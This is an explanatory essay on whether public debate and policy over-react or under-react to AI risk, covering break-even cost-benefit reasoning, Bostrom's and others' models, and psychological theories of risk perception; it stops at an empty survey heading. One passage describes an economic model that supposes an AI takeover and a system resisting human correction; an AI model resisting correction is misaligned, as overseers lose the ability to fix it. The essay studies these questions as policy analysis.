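# Over-reaction and under-reaction to AI risk: the public debate, its effects on policy, and whether risk-proportionate governance corrects it

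## What counts as over-reacting or under-reacting to a risk

The immediate harms of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning those it already causes or is close to causing, include bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. Its most extreme risk is existential, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. People who study and build AI disagree widely about how likely the worst of these harms are, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Some critics see panic in the public debate and others see complacency. To correct both, officials and scholars often propose risk-proportionate governance, meaning rules whose strictness rises with the probability and severity of the harm they address.

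An over-reaction is a response whose drawbacks outweigh the harm people could expect it to prevent, given what they knew at the time. An under-reaction is a failure to take a measure whose expected benefits outweighed its drawbacks, given the same knowledge. Neither depends on how alarmed a government is, since it can choose a sensible measure while frightened or waste a great deal of money while calm.

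### Who makes the accusations

In an interview that UnHerd (2023) released on 10 November 2023, the philosopher Nick Bostrom said that concern about AI was still slightly below the best level, but he worried that it might rise too far. His worry carries some weight because he did as much as anyone to make existential risk from AI a respectable subject. Public concern had climbed steeply over the previous year, and he had begun to fear that speaking well of AI could become impossible. The result could be what he called a permafrost, in which nobody ever develops advanced AI. He thought that would be tragic, since he expects every really good future to pass through superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. He considered a permafrost unlikely, though less unlikely than a year before.

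Rob Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI. In a response to Bostrom, reprinted in the LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he wrote that under-reaction is "still hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". But he was answering a stronger claim than Bostrom had made, because he paraphrased Bostrom as seeing a "strong chance" of over-reaction. The two agree on more than the exchange suggests. Bensinger also thinks that never building advanced AI would be a catastrophe, and when asked for a realistic future in which humanity survives, he usually describes one with some over-caution. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* attributes the remaining difference mainly to how hard each thinks it would be to stop AI development, and then to Bensinger's very high estimate of the danger.

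The same post quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. He expects society to make both errors at once, taking dramatic steps that achieve little and neglecting simple ones that would help a lot more. That is quite possible because the definitions apply to individual measures, so it is misleading to ask only whether the public is too worried or not worried enough.

Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan, made this kind of charge against an actual policy. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026), he attacked an executive order that President Trump had signed earlier that month. The order formally set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models, the most capable AI systems, but Ball argued that it worked as compulsory licensing. The administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, and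 OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT 5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Yet nobody, including officials, seemed to know what a company had to do to get a licence. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, Ball argued that developers have only a few months after release to earn good margins on a model, so each week of delay hurts, and that nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved customers.

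Ball has an interest in the matter. He announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast episode from the same month, that he was leaving to build a policy team at OpenAI. That is a reason to check his calculations, which requires an agreed method of calculation.

### The break-even rule

A risk is a possible harm, and its size depends on how probable the harm is and how bad it would be. A false alarm is a warning of harm that would not have happened even if the warning had been ignored, and a missed alarm is a harm that happens after people have overlooked or dismissed it. False alarms can occur without over-reaction, and missed alarms without under-reaction. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks so that it misses very few, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go so that it convicts few innocent ones. Price (2024), in *Big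 bang, low bar*, takes this comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Few people would say the emergency room is over-reacting, because checking is a small burden and a missed heart attack can kill.

There is a standard formula for weighing the two errors. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied it to American spending against terrorism, in articles for Slate and Nieman Watchdog. A precaution is worth taking when

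p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, e the share of that loss the precaution would prevent, and C what the precaution costs. Dividing both sides by L × e gives the break-even probability, the probability of harm above which a given precaution is worth its cost:

p* = C / (L × e)

Suppose a measure costs $2 billion and would prevent 20% of a $500 billion loss. L × e is then $100 billion, and the measure breaks even at p = 2%. An observer who puts the probability at 0.5% expects the measure to save $500 million, less than it costs, and calls it an over-reaction. An observer who puts the probability at 5% expects it to save $5 billion, and would call government inaction an under-reaction. Both reason correctly and disagree only about the probability, but each may well consider the other hysterical or reckless.

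That number need not be p. Suppose both observers settle on 5%, but one of them thinks the measure would prevent only 5% of the loss. For that observer the break-even probability is 8%, so the measure isn't worth its cost even though the warning is believable. Much of the argument about slowing AI down is about e or C rather than p. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists ways in which a pause could misfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states, which would make e small. Or hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward more dangerously when it ends, which would make e negative. Ball's complaint about lost revenue and stranded data centres is about C, and his complaint that nobody knows the licensing requirements gives some reason to doubt e as well. Both complaints could be right whatever the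 true value of p.

In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), Mueller and Stewart applied the rule in reverse. Because nobody knows the probability of a terrorist attack, they asked how many attacks there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself, and left readers to judge whether that many were coming. The United States had spent more than a trillion extra dollars on domestic security in the decade after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they found the increase excessive. They also accused officials of dwelling on worst cases without asking how likely they were.

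### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge and Bonn, thinks many commentators on AI make the opposite mistake of forgetting that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposed "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for this principle.

The principle follows from the break-even rule. If C and e are fixed, the break-even probability is inversely proportional to L. For the same $2 billion measure, still preventing 20% of the loss, raising the loss to $5 trillion lowers the break-even probability from 2% to 0.2%. At $500 trillion, it is 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

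Price aimed the slogan at a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and dismissed "fearmongering narratives". Price argues that to set such a risk aside safely, one has to be confident that its probability is below a very low bar, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to be that confident. The burden of proof therefore falls more heavily on those who want to drop the subject, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial. This seems right about the dismissal, but the editorial also complained that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present harms. That complaint is about C, so a low bar for p does not answer it. Price responds to it separately, arguing that regulation has to deal with both kinds of harm and that decisions about today's AI may narrow the choices open later.

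The slogan is also limited because it addresses only when to take a risk seriously, not whether a response would work or what its drawbacks would be. For example, a probability high enough to justify a research programme may be far too low to justify a ban.

More troublingly, the probability needed to justify a precaution can fall almost to zero if the claimed harm is large enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure that the promise is false, but whatever tiny probability he gives it, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. The same reasoning applies to threats. At odds of one in a million, the invented $2 billion measure would be worth its cost as soon as somebody claimed a loss above $10 quadrillion,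 and anyone can make such a claim. People could then use tiny probabilities of vast harm to justify forbidding almost everything.

Price suspects that something like this made NASA officials scornful in January 1986, when engineers advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in freezing weather. One official asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. NASA launched anyway, cold rubber seals in the boosters failed, and the crew of seven died.

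Price grants that the objection is reasonable and makes two replies. The first is that any practical use of the principle has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, who in the case of AI include some of the field's leading scientists. The second is that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are very far from tiny. This second reply does separate AI from the mugger's case, but it relies on those estimates, which other experts dispute, and it leaves the general puzzle unsolved. Price could have added that the mugger tells Pascal about the possible losses on only one side. Forbidding a technology may also carry a small chance of an enormous loss, as in Bostrom's permafrost example. With huge numbers on both sides, the calculation no longer rules out everything, but it doesn't point to a clear choice either. Lawyers have a similar dispute over how much evidence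 of catastrophe regulators should demand. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against current regulation of AI for existential risks, and Cass Sunstein, who accepts a large margin of safety where the harm could be catastrophic.

### How far the bar can move

Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the tolerable risk from species-threatening AI. Bostrom's 2026 paper arrives at an upper limit of 97%.

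Bostrom gets the second figure by supposing that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, doing so still lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

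The limit depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same formula would put the limit at 33%. The limit also depends on counting only the remaining years that people alive today would lose to extinction, and not the loss of all later generations. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the wider view for other work. This first model also compares only launching now with never launching. When he adds the option of waiting while safety research progresses, a substantial starting risk usually justifies some delay, typically a single-digit number of years. Bostrom says he is not recommending any particular policy, but Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing towards superintelligence. Häggström says the paper came as a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a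 leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, presents an economic model with a far stricter result. A benevolent planner decides whether to accept transformative AI, meaning AI that would remake the economy. In one case, an AI takeover brings an immediate 0.003% risk of extinction, and a further chance of extinction 50 years later if the system turns out to resist human correction. The planner accepts only if the probability of such resistance is below 1.2%. Even using AI scientist Yann LeCun's low risk estimates, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* concludes that humanity's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

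This is a claim of under-reaction, but its figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The planner compares a risky future with one in which the good outcome is certain, so the money buys complete safety. This sets e at 100% in the break-even rule, which no laboratory can achieve. Present spending on safety is close to zero as a share of world output and may well be far too low, but showing that would require an estimate of how much risk the next billion dollars would remove.

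### Why outcomes do not settle the charge

Waiting to see what happens does not reliably show who was right about a risk, and the Year 2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900, and in the late 1990s engineers warned of failures in banking, power supply and transport. Firms and governments repaired or replaced their systems, which by common estimates cost several hundred billion dollars worldwide. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered faults but no disaster.

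Some people concluded that it had been a false alarm, and others that the repairs had worked. A quiet New Year's Day fits both conclusions, since p × L may have been small all along or e may have been large. Critics of the spending point to countries that started late, spent little and also had few problems. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on computers and could use fixes that others had already paid for. Even if we knew what would have happened without the repairs, that would not quite settle whether there was an over-reaction, because a manager in 1997 had to decide without knowing it. The answer may also differ between systems. Repairing a power grid's software in advance could have been well worth the money, even if it would have been cheaper to fix some office program only after it failed.

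The absence of harm is weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. The physicist Richard Feynman, writing for the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers there put it at about 1 in 100, a contrast Price repeats. *Challenger*'s last flight was the programme's twenty-fifth. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still about 79%, so those flights gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. The accident was much stronger evidence, because it was a thousand times more likely on the engineers' estimate than on the managers'. If the disaster were human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

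People still judge by outcomes, and this affects whom they listen to next time. Bostrom thinks one way a campaign for a pause could backfire is that governments ignore it, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave the warning lose credibility. Yet someone who warns of a 5% chance of disaster should expect no disaster 19 times out of 20. A pause that comes too early could do similar damage by persuading the public that pauses are pointless before the time when one would help.

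### Disproportion on purpose

People who accuse others of panic or complacency assume that somebody has made a mistake. Moshe Maor, a political scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started from much the same assumption. His paper *Policy overreaction* (Maor, 2012) uses overconfidence, people's tendency to put too much faith in their own intuitions, to explain policies that do "too much" or come "too soon". The wider term in this work is disproportionate policy response, which means a lack of fit between a policy's costs and its benefits. Maor's classic examples are the American response to the 2001 attacks and the federal response to Hurricane Katrina. On this account, over-reactions impose costs without offsetting benefits. Under-reactions yield a smaller net benefit than some alternative would have, so a policy can do good and still be an under-reaction.

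Maor later came to think that governments sometimes over-react or under-react deliberately, and that doing so can succeed. *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018) takes its main examples from finance. In the crisis of 2007–2008, central banks followed an old doctrine of lending freely in a panic, even though nobody could say what the collateral was worth. Congress allotted $700 billion to rescue the banks, and cut the sum to $475 billion once the danger had passed. In 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Maor thinks the promise worked because it was vague and unconditional. Governments that deliberately under-react put cost before effectiveness and commit themselves only conditionally. Maor's example is Britain's "no-regret" approach to climate adaptation, which favours general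 resilience over defences built for any one forecast, and which fell short when the predicted winter floods came. Governments defend such policies partly by saying they want to wait for more information, an argument that is also familiar in AI policy.

Draghi's promise calmed the markets and cost very little, so it is odd to call it an over-reaction if the word means that costs exceed benefits. Only the language was out of proportion. Maor's category includes it because it covers policies that policymakers merely perceive as disproportionate or describe in extreme terms, as well as those whose costs and benefits don't match. Under the break-even rule, only a real mismatch between costs and benefits counts as an over-reaction. Whether a government uses apocalyptic or soothing language about AI therefore doesn't determine how well it regulates AI.

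Politicians may also have their own reasons for a real mismatch between the risk and the response. Maor (2019) argues in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response* that intentional over-reactions come largely from leaders who are vulnerable to voters and want to pander to public opinion or signal how far they will go. Such a measure may comfortably pass the break-even test for the minister even though it fails for the public. Better risk estimates would not correct it, because nobody misjudged the risk.

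Showing that a government over-reacted or under-reacted deliberately is hard. Maor asks for evidence that policymakers saw the option as disproportionate, that they set their policy instruments in a way very likely to produce such a response, and that they developed and debated the decision carefully. Gathering this evidence takes first-hand knowledge and eyewitness accounts, which a critic who looks only at the finished policy doesn't have.

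## Theories of why people exaggerate some risks and neglect others

Voters and officials can also misjudge a risk in good faith. Since the 1970s, psychologists, lawyers and political scientists have proposed several explanations of how this happens. Some imply that public concern about AI should rise sharply after a shock and then fall, while others imply that it should stay high for decades or that the public should split into camps that never converge.

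### Dread and the unknown

Engineers in the 1970s usually measured a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the deaths it would cause, and opposition to nuclear power made little sense by that measure. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues in Oregon asked people what they found risky and why. Their work founded the psychometric paradigm, survey research that explains perceived risk by the qualities people see in a hazard, chiefly dread and unfamiliarity.

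Researchers gave a list of thirty activities and technologies, including swimming, handguns and nuclear power, to students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a service club and a group of risk experts. Each person judged how risky the items were and rated them on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces correlated scales to a few underlying dimensions. In this and later, larger surveys, two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. They were dread, which combined lack of control, catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, and the unknown, which combined newness, delayed effects and poor scientific understanding.

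Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on every undesirable quality. The students and the League members ranked it the riskiest of the thirty items, while the experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the students and League members thought it caused fewer deaths in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, and their ranking reflected the deaths they expected in a bad year.

This helps explain why an accident can frighten people far beyond its death toll. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), which brought the research to a wide scientific audience, calls such accidents signals because people treat them as evidence of what is still to come. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) observes that a train wreck may kill many people but cause little stir beyond their families and friends, since everyone understands trains. A small accident in a nuclear reactor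 or a genetics laboratory may cause an uproar if it suggests that nobody is in control. Some events carry a strong signal without hurting anyone, including two kinds that are familiar in AI. The public may infer that managers are hiding something when an official resigns on grounds of conscience, or that the experts don't understand the hazard when scientists quarrel over a study.

On this theory, advanced AI should worry people steadily because it is new, its developers can't fully explain how it works, and its worst-case scenario is about as catastrophic as possible. Worry should rise sharply after an accident that looks like a loss of control, even one that does little damage. Familiarity should reduce worry, and people who use a chatbot every day may come to worry about AI roughly as little as they worry about cars.

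The two dimensions are less stable than this account implies. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), in the *Journal of Risk Research*, applied nine standard measures to American survey data on Covid-19, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences still grouped together, as did being unknown to the public and unknown to scientists. But for two of the four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure belonged to a third factor. If the same is true of AI, people's resentment at having no say in its arrival could vary separately from their fear of disaster, and evidence that AI is safe would do little to reduce that resentment. Diseases and vaccines are very different from AI, so these results are only weak evidence about how people see AI.

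### What comes easily to mind

Psychometric surveys explain which hazards frighten people better than they explain why fear rises one year and falls the next. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, people listened to lists that had slightly more names of one sex but famous names only of the other. Of the 99 people who were then asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the one with the famous names.

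Judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind often works, because common things tend to be easy to recall. It fails when examples are memorable for some other reason, or when there are none. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake and then declines as memories fade. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood. Concern about AI will probably also rise after vivid incidents and subside between them. People will probably underrate the risk of human extinction, because nobody can recall an instance of it. Films about killer robots may supply the missing images, but people will then overrate dangers that resemble the films and overlook others.

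Sunstein adds a second mechanism. He argues that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it is (L in the break-even rule) and pay too little attention to how likely it is (p). His clearest evidence comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), in which people said what they would pay to avoid an imaginary experiment. When the experiment carried a risk of a $20 penalty, the median offer rose from $1 for a 1% chance to $18 for a 99% chance. When the risk was a painful but harmless electric shock, the offer rose only from $7 to $10.

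Sunstein tested whether emotion makes people less sensitive to probability by asking 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and students read either a plain or a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the average offer was about $71 for the lower risk and $194 for the higher one. With the gruesome description, it was about $133 and $241. Emotion seemed to make students less responsive to probability, but the difference was not statistically significant. Standard theory implies that the offers should rise at least tenfold. Neither group's offers rose nearly that much, so the students seem to have had trouble with small probabilities whether or not the description upset them.

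Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that people prefer a duller prize when they are sure to get it but the emotionally attractive one when the chance is small. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, records that the Many Labs 2 project failed to reproduce this companion finding in 2018 and found a very small effect in the opposite direction. This doesn't refute the shock experiment, which was a separate test, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that experiment.

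Neglect of probability can produce complacency as well as panic, because people tend to sort risks into safe and unsafe. In insurance experiments described by Sunstein, people offered little or nothing to insure against a risk below a certain threshold, and far more than the expected loss above it. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1%. A person who thinks this way could go from ignoring AI to finding it intolerable without ever considering it moderately risky. Risk-proportionate governance depends on people being able to think about that middle range.

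### Cascades and amplification

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain why individual mistakes about risk sometimes accumulate across a population instead of cancelling out. In an availability cascade, people express a belief, others find it more plausible because they hear it more often, and those people then express it too.

A cascade usually starts with a striking event. Suppose Ames seems to believe that a waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but little information, so he goes along with Ames. Cotton would have dismissed one alarmed neighbour but takes two seriously. By the time the belief reaches Entin, all his friends hold it, and he assumes so many people can't be wrong. Each new believer looks like further evidence, although nobody except perhaps Ames has examined the risk. Concern for reputation then strengthens the effect. People who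 still have doubts keep quiet or profess alarm to avoid seeming callous, and their doubts drop out of public discussion. Activists, companies and officials can also start or feed a cascade deliberately.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a dump containing 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements. The Environmental Protection Agency said the water was safe to drink, but local newspapers ran frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests. The state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families. In 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a study that the agency's reviewers had not yet assessed, which found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents.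 President Carter then ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law for cleaning up waste sites the same year, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

Follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and Kuran and Sunstein treat the episode as a very expensive mistake. They may have been too confident, because in 2011 New York health researchers reported that women living at the canal before the evacuation had had more premature births than women elsewhere in upstate New York. Even so, a real hazard can receive far more money than it deserves, and Kuran and Sunstein point out that smoking and poor diet were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

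The implications of cascades for AI are less clear. Kuran and Sunstein call the resulting beliefs fragile, because they rest on so little information that a small shock can reverse them. But in a 1987 study, seven years after Superfund, Americans still ranked waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem. Cascades can also keep a danger hidden. If a powerful columnist ridicules a worry, people who privately share it may pretend to be calm to protect their careers, until most of society dismisses a grave risk. Something like this may have happened with AI. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, said that coverage drawing on science fiction had deterred some academics from the subject of existential risk.

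Kasperson and colleagues describe a broader process, the social amplification of risk, through which media, groups and institutions increase or reduce public concern about a hazard. They compare it to a signal passing through relay stations, among them scientists, agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. People at each station drop part of the message, strengthen another part and add their own interpretation. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts, drama and loaded symbols tend to strengthen the signal. People then act on the version they receive, and their actions have further effects.

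Some of these effects harm bystanders. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25%, regardless of who made it. An accident at one AI company could similarly hurt its most careful competitors. Other effects increase the original danger. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, nuclear operators around the world shut down and restarted their plants more often for safety checks, even though shutting down and restarting are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

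The same process can also reduce concern about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues list indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt and the carcinogens in some peanut butter as serious hazards that aroused little public interest. Their framework accommodates such cases almost too easily, because analysts can call a rise in concern about AI amplification and a fall attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues presented the framework as the beginning of a theory, and left open whether a finished one could predict which new hazards would cause a public outcry.

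### How attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), Anthony Downs argued that American concern about most domestic problems passes through five stages, more or less regardless of whether the problems are getting worse. First, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are also euphoric about how quickly society can solve the problem. Third, they realise that solving it would cost a great deal and that millions of people benefit from the arrangements that cause it. Fourth, they feel discouraged, threatened or bored and lose interest, often as they turn to a newer issue. Fifth, the problem gets little public attention, though concern occasionally revives.

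Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it harmed a minority much more than everyone else, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting in itself, or no longer was. Many of AI's immediate harms fit this description. Fraud and job loss hurt some people badly while many others enjoy cheaper or better services. Existential risk fits less well because it threatens everybody, but nobody is suffering from it yet, so daily experience won't remind people of it.

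Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 changes to American federal bodies between 1933 and 1982, counting each time the government created, replaced or abolished one. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and activity peaked either along with public concern or just after it. It then fell, but seldom back to where it had started. In five areas highlighted in the paper, including defence, welfare and transport, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, showed no such rise, and the growth of the federal government as a whole may explain part of the increase elsewhere. Still, a short period of alarm can leave behind agencies that keep working after the public has moved on, so a fall in concern about AI would not show that policy had lapsed.

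### Why people neglect large risks

Optimism bias, the tendency to expect a better future for oneself than for other people, can also keep people from becoming alarmed in the first place. In a study that the psychologist Neil Weinstein published in 1980, 258 students compared their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average they thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely, which could not be true of the whole group. Sunstein connects this bias to a wish to avoid anxiety, which leads people to treat a small risk as no risk at all. Workers might accept that AI will destroy many jobs but still assume that theirs is safe, which would weaken their demand for a policy. The bias explains less about reactions to the risk of extinction, because extinction would happen to everyone.

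People also find it hard to picture exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. In experiments from 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rapidly growing series of numbers, and the answers fell far short. If an AI ability doubled every year, it would reach 32 times its starting level after five years, but someone who extended the first year's increase in a straight line would expect only six times. Someone who makes this mistake will judge today's systems too weak to be dangerous and put off precautions. A person who has learned to expect doubling can make the opposite mistake when growth levels off.

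Very large losses can leave people numb. Jason Matheny, quoted by Critch and Krueger, wrote in 2007 that people may not be good at grasping the significance of very large numbers, as in catastrophic outcomes, or of very small probabilities over long periods. David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees. People valued saving them less when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. If people's feelings respond more to proportions and pictures than to totals, they may feel little difference between a disaster that kills a million people and one that kills eight billion.

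This seems to contradict probability neglect, in which people fixate on how bad an outcome is. The two can be reconciled if people react to outcomes they can picture. A single gruesome cancer is easier to imagine than the end of the species. The same person might then over-react to a vivid AI accident and under-react to the risk of extinction.

People may also respond less to warnings after earlier ones have proved false, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. Critch and Krueger worried about this happening with AI. They wrote that if people raise too many unreasonable concerns in the name of existential safety, discussion of the subject could come to look inflammatory and counterproductive.

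The best field evidence comes from tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, those in areas with more false alarms killed and injured more people. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The survey evidence is more confusing. In 2015 Joseph Trainor and colleagues found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but that people's impressions of the local false-alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate, so it is hard to see how the false alarms were affecting them. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people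 in the south-eastern states in 2019 and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

A cry-wolf effect probably exists in some circumstances, and Simmons and Sutter's estimate is large enough to matter. But people don't stop listening after a few false alarms, even when most warnings are wrong. Applying this to AI takes some guesswork. A tornado warning covers a specific place and expires within the hour, so everyone soon learns whether it was false. Few warnings about AI come with a date, so they are hard to prove false, but critics can easily declare them false too early. Tornadoes also keep striking somewhere, which reminds people why the warnings exist.

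Fear of raising a false alarm can lead to under-reaction. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. If AI researchers do the same, the public will hear a milder account than researchers give each other in private.

### Division that lasts

All these theories treat the public more or less as one body that worries too much or too little. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, instead expects people to keep disagreeing with each other. According to his theory, cultural cognition, people accept or reject evidence about a risk depending on how well it fits their groups' values. People who value markets and individual initiative tend to doubt that industry is dangerous, while those who distrust inequality and commerce tend to believe it is. This can make sense for each person, because one voter's opinion about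 the climate has no effect on the climate, but a voter whose opinion clashes with the group's may lose friends.

In 2009 Kahan and his colleagues asked Americans about nanotechnology, which most had barely heard of. People with different cultural values held similar views until they read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits, and then they divided along cultural lines. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 Americans, his team found that those with the greatest scientific literacy and skill with numbers were the most divided over climate change. If AI follows this pattern, more public information would widen disagreement, and each side would interpret the next accident as support for its own view. Critch and Krueger listed politicisation among the ways discussion of existential risk from AI could break down. Most risks never become tied to political identity, though, and those from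 AI need not either.

Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, explains differences in risk perception between groups and nations without making values central. Different examples come to mind in different groups, and cascades spread them. Group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to grow more extreme as they talk, widens the gap. If Sunstein is right, giving both sides the same examples should bring them closer, but on Kahan's account both sides will interpret the examples to suit themselves.

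### Whether the experts hold the right answer

Calling a judgement biased requires a standard for the correct judgement, and research on risk has often taken that standard from experts. Slovic objected to this early on, arguing that lay people ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk because they used a wider idea of risk, not because they misjudged the number of deaths. Their idea included whether people consented to the hazard, whether it could end in catastrophe, and what it would leave to later generations. Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues later denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. That is hard to reconcile with their own list of neglected hazards, which includes radon, because a hazard can only be neglected if it is more dangerous than people think.

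Sunstein concedes that ordinary people sometimes care, quite rationally, about values that experts disregard, but he argues that this doesn't excuse neglecting probability. In his view, a person who treats a 1% chance of harm almost like a 99% chance is thinking less clearly than an expert who counts the expected deaths, rather than applying richer values. He wanted to give more authority over risk to experts largely insulated from politics. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) reply in *Fear of Democracy* that he overlooks culture. If disputes about risk are partly disputes about how to live, they argue, giving experts this authority settles a question of values without asking the public, and the experts have cultural commitments too.

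Sunstein's case is strong where people contradict themselves. People who would pay about the same to remove one risk as to remove another ten times as large are making a mistake, whatever they value. His case is weaker where lay people disagree with experts, and weaker still for AI. The experts who ranked nuclear power twentieth could consult records of deaths, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and experts on AI disagree enormously with each other. Sunstein allows in a footnote that when people can't assign probabilities, they might do well to focus on the worst case. Many people who worry about AI could say they are in that situation.

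### What the theories predict for AI

The theories differ most clearly over how public concern should change across several years.

| Theory | Expected course of concern about AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Psychometric paradigm | Steady worry, with jumps after accidents that suggest a loss of control | Worry fades while people still find AI dreadful and mysterious |
| Availability and probability neglect | Swings that follow vivid incidents | Heavily reported incidents change little |
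| Availability cascades | Sudden alarm or sudden silence, either of which may last | People express the same views in public and in private throughout |
| Social amplification | A rise or a fall, depending on media and institutions | Concern stays the same however media and institutions treat AI |
| Issue-attention cycle | A surge, then a decline to somewhat above the starting level | Concern keeps growing after the costs of action become plain |
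| Optimism bias and numbness | Steady neglect of personal and very large losses | People prepare for their own job loss, or rank extinction far above smaller disasters |
| Cry-wolf effect | A weaker response after each failed warning | Response holds up after prominent warnings fail |
| Cultural cognition | Lasting polarisation between cultural groups | Opposed groups change their minds together |

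## Surveys: how worried the public is and how much that changes

### What people mean when they call AI risky

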